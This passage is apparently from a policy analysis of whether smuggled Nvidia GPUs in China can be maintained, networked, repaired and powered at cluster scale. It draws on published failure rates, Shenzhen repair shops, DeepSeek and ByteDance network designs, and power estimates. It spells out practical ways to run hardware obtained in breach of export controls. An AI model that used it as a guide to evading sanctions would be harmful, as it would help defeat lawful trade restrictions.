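| 256 | 8.2 days | 109 minutes | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 5.1 hours | 17 minutes | 9% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 51% | 91% |

The column for twice the failure rate is meant to represent smuggled hardware, which may include used or refurbished chips and may have been handled roughly in transit. We don't know that it fails twice as often. If it did, the owner of 256 chips would barely notice, while the owner of 10,000 would get about 6% less work out of them. That would be a drawback, but hardly the "dead end" Jensen Huang described.

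Slow restarts waste more time. The Korean cluster took 33 minutes on average to load its data and checkpoint after a stop. If every restart took that long, a job on 10,000 chips would lose 17% of its time at Llama 3's failure rate and 30% at twice that rate. With ten-minute restarts but the failure rate that *TrainMover* cites, it would lose about 35%, a poor result but still better than Meta's with OPT-175B.

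A skilled operator can keep losses below these estimates. The formula predicts a loss of 13% for Llama 3, but Meta lost less than 10%. ByteDance's system copies checkpoints to the memory of other servers while training continues, so it can save after every step with an overhead of under 1%. Operators don't always save at the right interval, even when doing so is easy. For most of the Korean run, they saved every 134 minutes, although the formula's recommended interval was 45 minutes.

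Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training job on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes and take ten minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for training. They call this unacceptable. Their estimate also implies almost three times as many failures per server as in their job on 32,000 chips, so assuming that failures rise only in proportion to the number of servers may be too optimistic for very large clusters.

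Their solution is to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, with a complete copy of the model in each group. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the others continue training without it until it catches up. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. Someone with 100,000 smuggled chips would need something similar, but so does Meta, even with full warranty coverage. The obstacle at this size is mainly a software problem, which Nvidia's repair service would not solve.

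Inference on separate servers avoids most of these losses. *ReviveMoE* describes how to restore an inference service after a hardware failure before the broken part is back in service, even when the model is spread over many chips.

### What a warranty normally provides

When a server fails in a well-run cluster, the job restarts on a spare, so training does not have to wait for the repair. ByteDance keeps enough tested machines on standby to cover 99% of the simultaneous failures it expects, which means only four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. The spares are ready to join within a minute or two, and staff replenish the pool afterwards.

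On IBM's Vela cluster, about 2% of the servers crashed each month on average, and 5% in the worst month. The most common cause was the baseboard that holds the GPUs. IBM then had to take the server out of the cluster until someone, usually the vendor, fixed or replaced it. IBM's own staff could replace ordinary memory modules, which got a server back much sooner. IBM kept about 10% of its servers in reserve so that it would always have enough working machines.

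Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU with a new one if it is still under its three-year warranty. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes in its simulations that a hardware failure takes three to five days to fix, but notes that parts in high demand may take longer. So a legal owner also has to wait, but doesn't have to find the part or pay for it.

Large customers get engineering help from Nvidia as well as parts. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a Meta study, thanks Nvidia's teams in Israel for helping to diagnose failures and slow connections. Nvidia was also one of five organisations that ran the Korean cluster together. When that cluster first grew to 60 servers, loading the training data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. The problem had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. Specialists in the model,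 storage, hardware and scheduling software worked together to find the cause, and reduced the loading time to under eight minutes.

Probably the best evidence for Nvidia's position is that some problems appear only when a cluster is at full size, and Nvidia has seen more large clusters than anyone else. But its help is most valuable for problems that nobody has solved before. Meta, ByteDance and others have since published their solutions, which are available to engineers in Shenzhen.

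### How many spares 10,000 chips would need

The owner of a smuggled cluster has to rely on spares, salvage and repairs instead of a steady supply of new parts. How much of each the owner needs depends on how many GPUs fail in a year, and there is no good published figure for this. There are three rough ways to estimate it for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

Meta's engineers attributed 214 interruptions of its 32,000-GPU job directly to a GPU's memory, computing circuits or temperature. That is equivalent to about 330 a year per 10,000 chips. Llama 3's training had 268 GPU-related interruptions, equivalent to about 1,100 a year per 10,000 chips. Both rates probably overstate how many chips died, because a reset fixes many faults, but they also exclude any chips that failed while not in use for the job.

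The third estimate comes from industry sources in China, who told Reuters in July 2025 (republished by BNN Bloomberg) that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily it is used and how well it is maintained. In a cluster with chips of mixed ages, that would mean 2,000 to 5,000 repairs a year. Either GPUs in China fail far more often than Meta's, perhaps because of their age and maintenance, or the sources are exaggerating or counting minor repairs that Meta's statistics don't include.

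Without any repairs, 1,100 GPU failures in a year, spread randomly over 1,250 servers, would leave about 59% of the servers with at least one dead GPU. An owner who retired all of those servers would lose more than half the cluster, while an owner who moved the surviving GPUs between servers would lose only 11% of the chips. With 330 dead GPUs, the losses would be 23% and 3%. Servers stripped for their GPUs would also provide spare power supplies, fans, memory modules and network cards.

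Moving GPUs between servers takes care and testing, and the owner needs servers of the same type. A damaged baseboard makes eight working GPUs unusable until the owner finds a replacement board. Chips bought from many different sellers may also be poor replacements for one another. Even so, a cluster that loses 3% to 11% of its chips each year would still have between 70% and 90% of them after three years, the length of a normal warranty.

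If failed servers can be repaired, the owner can keep the cluster at full size by holding enough servers in reserve. The number out of service at any time is the number of failures per day times the days each repair takes. At 1,100 faults a year, or about three a day, about 15 servers are out of service if Nvidia replaces a GPU in five days. If a local repair takes 30 days, about 90 are, or 7% of the cluster. IBM's reserve of 10% would be 125 servers, enough if repairs take up to 41 days on average.

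Cui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by using Delta's record to simulate larger systems. They found that operators would need 5% to 20% more hardware to make up for GPU failures, even with normal support. Without a warranty, a smuggled cluster would need extra hardware near the upper end of that range or somewhat beyond it. The owner has to buy more servers than a legal customer would, but can still run the cluster.

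### What the Shenzhen repair shops can do

About a dozen small firms already do these repairs, according to the same Reuters report, which gives details of two in Shenzhen. One had repaired Nvidia's gaming GPUs for 15 years before it turned to AI chips in late 2024. Its owners set up a separate company to meet the strong demand, and that company says it repairs up to 500 AI chips a month. The other firm used to rent out GPUs and says it can repair up to 200 a month.

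The first firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, depending on the fault, and the second charges about 10% of the original price. Their services include testing software, diagnosing circuit board and memory faults, repairing fans and replacing broken parts. In social media advertisements, the first firm shows a test room with space for 256 servers, where it can run repaired chips under conditions similar to a customer's data centre. If it filled that room with eight-GPU servers, it could test 2,048 chips at once.

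The two firms claim they can repair a combined 700 chips a month. If that is accurate, it is plenty for one cluster of 10,000 chips.

| Basis of the estimate | GPU faults a year per 10,000 chips | Per month | Share of the two firms' claimed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 330 | 28 | 4% |
| Llama 3 | 1,100 | 92 | 13% |
| Chinese industry sources | 2,000 to 5,000 | 167 to 417 | 24% to 60% |

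At the first firm's prices, repairs would cost 3.3 to 22 million yuan a year under the two lower estimates. That is about the price of one to seven B200 servers at traders' 2025 quotes, so an owner of 1,250 servers could afford the repairs.

But the owner has to share the repair shops with everyone else. At Meta's fault rates, Epoch AI's lower estimate of 290,000 smuggled chips by the end of 2025 would imply between 9,600 and 32,000 GPU faults a year. If the ten or so other firms each repaired 200 chips a month, the whole trade could handle about 32,000 a year, just enough for the top of that range. The upper estimate of 1.6 million chips would imply at least 53,000 faults a year, far more than these firms could repair. The trade may have grown since July 2025, and owners may scrap many of the faulty chips. But an owner of 100,000 chips would need between 3,300 and 11,000 repairs a year,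 and should probably hire technicians rather than rely on the shops.

It is also unclear which faults the shops can fix. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* describes dried-out thermal paste, worn fans and bent connector pins as straightforward repairs. It says the shops can probably also replace small components in the power circuits and resolder a GPU whose joints have cracked. A cracked processor or a GPU whose internal layers have separated is beyond repair, but these faults are relatively rare. These claims are the writer's judgment, not test results, although they fit the services the shops advertise.

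The main doubt is whether repair shops can reliably fix memory faults. Memory caused more interruptions than anything else in Meta's recent job, and it sits in the same package as the processor, so nobody can swap it like an ordinary memory module. The shops say they repair GPU memory faults, but nobody has published how often they succeed or how many repaired chips come back for further repair.

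Putting a badly repaired chip back into a large training job can do more harm than leaving it out. On the Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Operators who put doubtful chips back into a large job may spend days looking for the cause of each new failure. A sensible owner would use repaired chips for inference or small jobs and keep the most reliable chips for training. That is easy in a data centre that does both, so repair shops can be useful without matching Nvidia's standards.

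The repair trade provides some evidence for both sides. The chips fail often enough to provide work for a dozen firms, and industry sources confirmed that failures were increasing as the hardware aged. But customers would be unlikely to pay up to 10% of a chip's original price for a repair if the chip were useless afterwards. The claim that only Nvidia and its partners can provide the service customers need is too strong, at least for A100s and H100s in clusters of up to about 10,000 chips.

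### Blackwell chips and NVL72 racks

The evidence on repair mostly concerns A100s and H100s, but smugglers have increasingly moved on to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Traders told Reuters in 2025 that customers were turning to the B200. The two repair firms mainly mentioned H100s and A100s, along with "a range of other chips". There seems to be no published case of an independent shop repairing a B200 or B300 board.

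Nvidia began shipping B200s in larger quantities in 2025, so if GPUs really last two to five years before they need repair, most repairs to B200s are still to come. New GPUs can also fail. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a Spanish-led team training on a brand-new cluster, which the report says made faulty GPUs more likely. The team had to restart the job by hand after each error, but still finished a model with seven billion parameters in 49 days of effective training time.

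Lablup's report has the best public data on how often B200s fail. Over 55 days, a cluster of 504 B200s had 17 recorded failures, including five NVLink errors, two memory errors and two GPUs that dropped off their server's internal connection. The training job stopped abnormally once every 56 hours. Per chip, that is almost twice the rate in Llama 3's training, but the sample is small and the cluster was new. Even at that rate, a job on 10,000 B200s would lose about 14% of its time with good checkpoints and ten-minute restarts. Blackwell servers therefore appear reliable enough for an independent owner to use. The report doesn't show whether that owner could repair them, because Nvidia helped with this cluster.

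The prospects are worse for the NVL72, a cabinet in which 72 GPUs work as one machine. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* notes that one failed GPU limits how its whole linked group can divide up a model's calculations. That group is eight GPUs in an ordinary server and 72 in an NVL72. At the rate of GPU faults seen in Llama 3's training, an NVL72 would have one about every six weeks. The true rate is probably higher, according to the paper, because the NVL72 has more memory and many more cables.

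The industry analysis *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) also lists "GB200 unreliability" and "backplane downtime" among its topics. The backplane connects the GPUs across the rack, and an ordinary eight-GPU server has no equivalent.

There is no published evidence that anyone has repaired an NVL72 without Nvidia or its partners. Salvage would also be difficult at first. Someone with a thousand H100 servers can strip a few for parts, but the owner of a single rack, like the one in the Shanghai loan documents, can only take parts from that rack.

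## Whether servers from many sources can be joined into one cluster

A server is useful for large-scale training only if it can exchange data quickly with thousands of others. Someone with smuggled servers has to build the network that connects them without Nvidia's help, and may also have to combine machines built by different makers at different times.

### The links inside a server and the network between servers

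An AI cluster has two networks. NVLink connects the GPUs inside a server, or across a whole rack in the NVL72. A second, much slower network connects the servers, and each GPU usually has its own network card for it. Most of the speeds below come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers. The speed for Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, comes from *Apertus* (2025).

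| Connection | Gigabytes per second for each GPU, in one direction |
|---|---|
| NVLink in a GB200 NVL72 rack | 900 |
| NVLink in an H100 server | 450 |
| NVLink in an H800 server | 200 |
| 400-gigabit network card between servers | 50 |
| 200-gigabit connection between servers on Alps | 25 |

A simplified training step shows why both networks matter. Suppose 10,000 H100s are training a model with 10 billion parameters, and each chip has just calculated how it would change every parameter. At two bytes per parameter, each chip holds 20 gigabytes of results. The chips can combine them in three stages:

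1. The eight GPUs in each server add up their results over NVLink, so that each GPU ends up with the server's total for one eighth of the parameters. Each GPU sends 17.5 gigabytes, which takes 0.04 seconds.
2. Each GPU combines its eighth, 2.5 gigabytes, with those of the matching GPUs in the other 1,249 servers. It has to send about twice that amount, once to build up the total and once to pass on the result. This takes 0.1 seconds with a 400-gigabit card.
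3. The eight GPUs in each server share their finished eighths over NVLink, which takes another 0.04 seconds.

The whole exchange takes about 0.18 seconds if nothing delays it. Without NVLink, every GPU would have to send all its results through its network card, which would take 0.8 seconds. If the servers had NVLink but were connected to each other at only 10 gigabits per GPU, the exchange would take about four seconds, perhaps as long as the rest of the step.

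Larger models require GPUs to exchange data more often. One common method splits each layer of the model across several GPUs, which have to combine their partial results after every layer. DeepSeek avoided this method when it trained its V3 model on H800s, because their NVLink connections were too slow. Smuggled H100s don't have this problem, since their NVLink is more than twice as fast.

Software can also reduce the network speed that a cluster needs. DeepSeek's recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model, often on different chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a program that sends some of this data while the GPU is still calculating with the rest. In the larger V4 model, each gigabyte per second of network speed is enough to keep up with 6.1 trillion calculations per second. A 400-gigabit network card could therefore keep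 up with about 300 trillion. The H800s averaged roughly 400 trillion when DeepSeek trained V3, so at a similar pace most of the data transfer, but not all of it, would overlap with the calculations. DeepSeek reports speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, and it tested the method on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's.

### What 10,000 chips need besides GPUs

DeepSeek's network for V3 shows roughly what other parts a cluster needs. Each server has eight InfiniBand cards, one per GPU, and a ninth card for storage. InfiniBand is a type of network, sold by Nvidia, designed for fast data exchange between servers. Each of the eight GPU cards connects to a separate network, which DeepSeek calls a plane. The first GPU of every server is on one plane, the second GPU on another, and so on. Data moves between planes inside a server, usually over NVLink.

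This arrangement saves switches. A plane has only one connection per server, so two layers of 64-port switches can serve 2,048 servers. Eight planes can therefore connect 16,384 GPUs without a third layer. By our calculation, 8,192 GPUs would need 384 switches, compared with 640 in Nvidia's plan for H100 clusters. For 10,000 GPUs, the parts would be roughly as follows:

| Part | Rough number | Who makes it | What could replace it |
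|---|---|---|---|
| Network cards | 11,250 | Nvidia, for InfiniBand | Ethernet cards |
| Switches | 480 | Nvidia, for InfiniBand | Ethernet switches, including Chinese ones |
| Cables and optical links | 20,000 | Many companies, including Chinese ones | The same parts from another supplier |
| Storage servers | 200 | Many server makers | Ordinary servers with suitable software |
| Management software | – | Nvidia and others | Open-source or in-house programs |

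The number of storage servers comes from *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which describes an older DeepSeek cluster. Zhao and colleagues estimate that their type of network costs $4,390 per GPU, or about $44 million for 10,000 GPUs. That estimate assumes normal prices, so a buyer who has to get InfiniBand parts through unofficial channels may pay more.

It is harder to say which of these parts a Chinese company can buy legally. The October 2022 rule covered chips that had both a high data rate and high computing performance, so it did not by itself bar switches or cables. But the US also blacklists some companies and restricts sales of ordinary parts for certain uses, such as supercomputers, so the same switch might be legal for one Chinese buyer and illegal for another. DeepSeek installed 400-gigabit InfiniBand, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory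 constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000 GPUs. They don't say whether those constraints applied to the chips or the network parts.

The other parts are less of an obstacle. Huawei makes Ethernet switches, and Chinese companies such as Innolight are among the world's largest makers of optical links, so a buyer in China does not depend on American sellers for either. Nvidia's InfiniBand is the only item in the table that is hard to replace with an identical part, but a buyer who can't get it can use Ethernet instead.

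Chinese companies have also written much of the management software themselves. DeepSeek has published the program that schedules jobs and handles faults on its older cluster, and it uses its own file system for storage. ByteDance wrote its own system for keeping large training jobs running. The components whose length Wan and colleagues report total about 40,000 lines of code, which is manageable for a large company but not for a small one. Nvidia's own tools can also cause problems. ByteDance traced some frozen jobs to faults in Nvidia's program for managing InfiniBand switches.

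### InfiniBand or Ethernet

Ethernet is the standard for most office and data-centre networks. Its usual form is poorly suited to training because the server's central processor has to handle all the data sent or received. InfiniBand avoids this with remote direct memory access, or RDMA, which lets a network card read and write another machine's memory directly. A newer form of Ethernet, called RoCE, also supports RDMA.

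Zhao and colleagues compared the two by timing very small messages:

| | InfiniBand | RoCE |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between servers on the same switch | 2.8 microseconds | 3.6 microseconds |
| Delay between servers on different switches | 3.7 microseconds | 5.6 microseconds |
| Typical ports per switch | 64 | 128 |

They add that InfiniBand is much more expensive. RoCE's extra ports also let two layers of switches connect four times as many devices.

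The additional delay of about two microseconds matters little for large transfers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one exchange between V3's experts takes about 120 microseconds on a 400-gigabit network, so the extra delay would add less than 2%. It matters more when many small messages have to wait for each other.

Congestion is a more serious problem for RoCE. It normally sends each stream of data along one fixed route. This works well for thousands of small, random streams, but training produces a few huge ones in a regular pattern, and several can end up on the same cable while other cables are idle. Switches can avoid this by spreading the data over all the available routes as conditions change, which greatly improved performance in DeepSeek's tests. Even so, Zhao and colleagues concluded in 2025 that RoCE did not fully meet the needs of large AI systems.

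Some large clusters use Ethernet successfully anyway. China Telecom trained its TeleChat2 models on up to 8,000 Huawei Ascend chips, connected by two layers of RoCE switches. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) says that the network balances the load between its links to prevent such collisions. Alps connects 10,752 Nvidia GH200s with Slingshot, an Ethernet-based network that, according to Zhao and colleagues, responds about as fast as InfiniBand. Alps is only partly comparable to a smuggled cluster, because the American company HPE supplied it as an integrated system. China Telecom's cluster is more relevant, since it used neither Nvidia's chips nor InfiniBand.

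ByteDance has also used RoCE for years in its recommendation systems, which choose what users see on TikTok and its Chinese news app Toutiao. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) reports that, compared with ordinary networking, RDMA reduced the average delay in fetching model data by 36% and the delay of the slowest 1% of transfers in training by 74%. Recommendation models place different demands on a network than language models do, so this mainly shows that ByteDance's engineers know how to run RoCE at scale.

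A buyer who can't get InfiniBand would therefore lose some performance and need more skilled engineers, but could still build a large cluster. Either kind of network also needs constant monitoring. Wan and colleagues' system checks ByteDance's network every 30 seconds, whereas the standard training software can take about ten minutes to notice a dead connection. They also plan for a rare switch failure that cuts off 32 servers at once. Replacing that many servers would take far more spares than are normally kept.

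### Mixed lots of servers

A buyer who orders 1,250 servers from Nvidia's partners can get identical machines, while one who buys from traders might get several chip generations, servers from three or four makers, and deliveries spread over many months. Differences between the machines matter because the chips in a synchronised training job have to wait for the slowest one at every step.

The most serious difference is between generations of chips. Suppose a buyer has 5,000 H200s and 5,000 B300s, and each B300 has 3.54 times the peak performance of an H200. If every chip gets the same amount of work, all 10,000 will run at the pace of an H200. The 5,000 B300s alone would do the work of 17,700 H200s, so adding the older chips would reduce the total by more than 40%. If the buyer could divide the work exactly according to speed, the two groups together would do the work of 22,700 H200s.

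*Tangram* (2026), a study of training on mixed hardware, found a milder version of this problem in a small test. The researchers trained a model with 13 billion parameters on four A100s and eight older V100s. Adding four more V100s with half as much memory didn't speed up training, because the added chips became the bottleneck. Two of the programs in the test could leave the weak chips out. A third used every chip and performed worse.

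Researchers have developed ways to divide the work unevenly between fast and slow chips. *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (2025) discusses giving the faster chips more of the model's layers, or the layers that need the most calculation, in clusters that mix A100s and H100s. Guo (2025), in *Zorse*, argues that many organisations have to pool different generations because GPUs are scarce and expensive. His system also lets fast and slow chips work on separate copies of the model, and he reports that it clearly outperforms earlier programs on mixed clusters. But each additional type of chip makes the planning harder, because chips differ in memory and network speed as well as calculation speed. *Poseidon* (2026) notes that existing methods can misjudge how long a step will take on mixed hardware, which makes it easy to choose a bad plan.

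Even chips with the same name can differ. Nvidia sold the A100 both as a module for its standard servers and as a plug-in card. An and colleagues measured the card at about 83% of the module's speed. A buyer who used both in one job would lose up to a sixth of the modules' performance.

Server makers also arrange the internal connections differently. When DeepSeek designed its older cluster, it gave the network card in each server a separate connection to the processor so that GPU traffic would not slow the card down. In a mixed cluster, a few servers with a worse layout could slow the rest. Different firmware, the low-level software stored on each device, can have the same effect if it sets different limits on power or speed. At ByteDance, a diagnostic tool once accidentally removed a speed setting, and the affected GPUs slowed down during training. Engineers can find such differences by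 testing every server before it joins the cluster, and can then give all the servers the same settings if they have the right firmware.

ByteDance's experience suggests that a sensible operator would avoid mixing chip types in one job. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,079 of the company's training jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. The scheduler gives every job GPUs of a single type. Even so, 42.5% of the jobs ran at least 10% slower than they would have if every worker had kept pace, and the delays wasted 10.4% of all the GPU time.

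Faulty machines caused most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slow jobs, while uneven division of the model or the training data was a much more common cause. But when a few faulty machines caused the delay, the job took about three times as long as it should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average slow job. ByteDance checks its machines for faults, and a buyer of used servers who did not would probably have more of these severe slowdowns.

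Deliveries spread over months are easier to handle than a mix of chips. The owner can start using the first servers while waiting for the rest, as long as the network has room to grow. DeepSeek's V3 network, for instance, could have supported eight times as many GPUs as the company installed.

The older DeepSeek cluster shows another way to combine groups of servers. It had two zones, connected by only a few cables, and each zone had about 600 servers and its own complete network. The scheduling program allowed at most one job at a time to use both zones, and arranged that job so that only one pair of servers had to communicate between them. A cluster of smuggled servers could have one zone for each type of server. Most jobs would then run on identical machines, though the largest possible job would be smaller or less efficient.

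The effect of mixing servers depends on the workload. Inference on separate servers hardly suffers, because a slow server just answers fewer requests. The same is true of generating attempts in reinforcement learning, if the program does not have to wait for the slowest server. Several medium-sized training jobs can each run on one group of matching servers. Mismatched servers are a much bigger problem for a single training job on all 10,000 chips, and a buyer who wants to run one would do better to wait for a matching set.

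Smuggled servers may come in matching lots. The records from the Shanghai site list equipment from Gigabyte, Supermicro and Dell, but the 32 H200 servers there all seem to be Gigabyte models, according to The Straits Times. Those 32 servers make up a complete block. The different makes also belonged to several companies, which may never have intended to connect them.

### What Chinese companies have built

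Chinese companies have published a lot about how they build large clusters. None of them says its hardware was smuggled, and in several cases it clearly was not.

| Cluster | Chips | Network between servers | Origin of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Fire-Flyer 2 | 10,000 A100s | InfiniBand | Built in 2021, before the US ban |
| DeepSeek, V3 | 2,048 H800s | InfiniBand | On legal sale until 2023 |
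| Tencent, Hunyuan-Large | H20s | InfiniBand | On legal sale at the time |
| ByteDance | 9,600 of the H100's generation | Eight 400-gigabit links per server | Not stated |
| China Telecom, TeleChat2 | Up to 8,000 Ascends | RoCE | Made by Huawei |

DeepSeek built Fire-Flyer 2 from plug-in A100s instead of Nvidia's standard servers. The eight GPUs in each server shared one 200-gigabit network card, so each GPU had about a sixteenth of the network speed of an H800 in the V3 cluster. The system used 122 switches, while An and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's standard design would have needed 1,320. The system cost about half as much as that design and used 40% less energy. The engineers made up for the slow connections by writing their own program for combining results between GPUs, which was faster than Nvidia's on these servers.

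Fire-Flyer 2 is now several generations old, and DeepSeek designed it mainly for models much smaller than today's. When large language models became important, the company had to add NVLink connections between pairs of cards. Still, the cluster shows that Chinese engineers could connect 10,000 Nvidia chips without copying Nvidia's design as early as 2021.

The V3 cluster was smaller but more advanced. Its engineers arranged the model's 256 experts so that each token (a short piece of text) went to at most four servers, which reduced traffic on the slower network. They also tested the eight-plane network against a more conventional one. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day on the eight-plane network and 272.5 billion on the conventional one, so DeepSeek saved on switches without losing speed, at least with 2,048 chips. Nobody has published a test of the design at its full size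 of 16,384 chips.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines the program that Tencent published with its Hunyuan-Large model, which was set up for servers with eight GPUs and several InfiniBand connections. Some of its detailed settings suggest that Tencent was using its own machines, since cloud customers can rarely change them. This is evidence of Tencent's skill at networking, not of smuggling, because Nvidia could sell the H20, a weaker chip, in China at the time. Alibaba has also built its own type of network for training on H800s, according to An and colleagues.

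ByteDance has the most experience with very large jobs. About 3.6% of the ByteDance jobs that Lin and colleagues studied, or around 110 in five months, used at least 5,000 GPUs. Communication between the GPUs caused very little of the delay in these jobs, which Lin and colleagues attribute to ample network capacity and careful tuning.

So at least some Chinese companies can build and run a network for about 10,000 GPUs without relying on Nvidia's standard design. Their skills should transfer to smuggled H100s and H200s, which belong to the same generation as the H800. This counts against Nvidia's claim that only Nvidia and its partners can provide the necessary support. But ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are among the largest technology companies in China, and DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good. A property developer or local government that buys a few hundred smuggled servers would have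 to hire engineers with similar skills or pay a company that employs them. One of the firms at the Shanghai site did advertise for engineers to work on H100s and H200s.

There is also little published design information about clusters of 100,000 chips in China. Anyone who built one from smuggled parts would have fewer examples to follow and would probably meet problems that do not appear in clusters of 10,000.

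### The NVL72 is harder

Most of the argument so far applies to eight-GPU servers. Companies such as Gigabyte assemble an NVL72 as a complete rack. The rack is about two metres tall, can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and needs much more power than a normal rack.

Joining several NVL72 racks is fairly ordinary work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that they connect through standard network cards and optical cables, using either InfiniBand or Ethernet. Connecting the GPUs inside each rack is harder, because every GPU has to reach the other 71 at full NVLink speed. Technicians can test eight-GPU servers separately and leave the bad ones out of a cluster, but a fault in an NVL72's connections may affect the whole rack.

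The rack's main advantage is that it can run very large models quickly. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast a model like V3 could produce text if communication were the only limit. For each of the model's 61 layers, the GPUs have to exchange data and then do calculations that take at least as long. On a 400-gigabit network, that takes 2 × 121 microseconds × 61 layers, or 14.8 milliseconds per token, so one user could get at most 67 tokens a second. With the faster connections of an NVL72, the same calculation gives about 1,200. Both numbers are theoretical limits, and a real system would be slower. But 67 tokens a second is faster than most people read, so eight-GPU servers are good enough for many services. The difference matters more for models that reason at length before they answer.

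Tom's Hardware reports that, according to unnamed sources, smugglers and their customers prefer eight-GPU servers because of their size and because they are easy to transport covertly. This claim was part of the disputed report about DeepSeek, but it is plausible for other reasons too. A server is easier to install, test and resell than a rack, and its owner can spread the risk over many machines.

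The GB300 rack in Shanghai is consistent with a preference for servers, since some buyers may want the faster system enough to accept the extra trouble. A second company at the site listed a "GB200 server" when it applied for a loan in late 2025, so the site may have had more hardware of this kind. The "GB200 server" could have been a complete rack or part of one.

The work needed to set up the GB300 rack also depends on whether it was shipped whole or in parts, which is not in the published records. If it arrived whole, the maker's internal wiring may have survived, and the owner mainly had to provide power, cooling and a network. If it was taken apart, technicians in China had to reconnect and test it without the maker's help. Some Chinese engineers have relevant experience, because Huawei builds its own large linked system, the CloudMatrix 384. But its chips and connections differ from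 Nvidia's, and there is no public evidence that anyone has rebuilt an NVL72 independently.

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 139 of these racks, and its owner would have to get nearly all of them working at the same time. Nvidia's argument about integrated systems is much stronger for these racks than for ordinary servers. But its importance is limited, because buyers can also get Blackwell chips in eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers and connect those with the kinds of network that Chinese companies already use.

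## Whether power and cooling are a limit

A working cluster also needs a building that can supply its electricity and remove its heat. A smuggled server uses as much power as a legal one. Nvidia doesn't supply that power, so its refusal to support smuggled servers matters less here than for repairs or network design. Power can still limit how many smuggled chips work together in one place, and investigators can use a buyer's access to power to check whether it intends to run the servers it has ordered.

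### What servers and racks draw

| System | GPUs | Power (kilowatts) | Kilowatts per GPU | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 10.2 | 1.28 | Air |
| B300 server | 8 | 14.5 | 1.81 | Air or liquid |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 120 | 1.67 | Liquid |

Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives the H100 figure as the maximum and says these servers run at or near their peak continuously when doing AI work. For the B300 server, Nvidia gives 14.5 kilowatts in its normal specifications and 15 kilowatts as the system's limit. A datasheet from the reseller AMAX (2025) lists 15.1 kilowatts for the version with its own power supplies. The rack's 120 kilowatts is less certain because it comes from a vendor's guide, *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide* (Jackes, 2026).

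Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Fans in an air-cooled server pull cool air in at the front and blow hot air out at the back, and the building's cooling system chills it again. The H100 server moves about 31 cubic metres of air a minute with its fans at 80% of full power, and the B300 server about 42 at 70%. Both need incoming air no warmer than 30°C, which ordinary data-centre cooling can manage.

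A hall with weak cooling can hold these servers if the owner spreads them over more floor space. Nvidia's plan puts four H100 servers in a rack, which needs 40.8 kilowatts, but it also allows two servers (20.4 kilowatts) or one (10.2). At one server per rack, 10,000 H100 chips would fill 1,250 racks instead of 313. The network then gets harder to build, because Nvidia's plan limits each InfiniBand cable to 50 metres. Nvidia also warns that customers who change the layout without consulting it risk serious performance problems. For a few dozen servers, though, the extra distance is easy to handle.

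Nobody can spread out an NVL72 in the same way, because its 72 GPUs have to sit close together to use their fast connections. Nvidia's planning guide specifies at least 4.445 cubic metres of air a minute per kilowatt, or 533 cubic metres a minute for a 120-kilowatt rack. That air would have to pass through a cabinet front 0.6 metres wide and two metres tall at about 27 kilometres an hour, and faster still through the narrow gaps between parts. Water can carry about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature, so about 150 litres a minute would remove the same heat.

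The owner of an NVL72 therefore needs pipes to the rack, pumps and a way to cool the returning water. An older data hall may have none of these, but they are ordinary industrial equipment that Chinese companies also make. According to Lenovo Press, a water-cooled system may not need chillers, which are a major expense. Buyers who want recent chips without installing liquid cooling can choose a B300 server, which Supermicro sells in an air-cooled version that is larger than the liquid-cooled one.

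### How many megawatts a cluster needs

Three assumptions are enough for a rough estimate of a whole site's demand:

1. Every server or rack draws the power listed above all the time.
2. Switches, storage and management computers add 11%. This is the share in Nvidia's plan for 127 H100 servers, with all the equipment at its peak.
3. Cooling and electrical losses add another 30% to the total. This is our assumption, and an efficient new site would need less, while an old hall might need more.

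An H100 server then needs 10.2 × 1.11 × 1.3 = 14.7 kilowatts from the grid, and a B300 server needs 20.9.

| Chips | H100 servers alone | H100 servers with network and cooling | B300 servers with network and cooling | NVL72 racks with network and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.33 MW | 0.47 MW | 0.67 MW | 0.69 MW |
| 10,000 | 12.8 MW | 18 MW | 26 MW | 24 MW |
| 100,000 | 128 MW | 184 MW | 262 MW | 240 MW |

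The estimate for 256 chips in NVL72s is slightly high because it assumes four full racks, which hold 288. The rack estimates also assume the same cooling overhead as for air-cooled servers, although liquid cooling probably uses less. The estimate for a cluster of around 10,000 chips may be low, because a cluster that size may need a third layer of switches. In Nvidia's design for 8,192 H100s, the additional switches would raise the network's share by about four percentage points.

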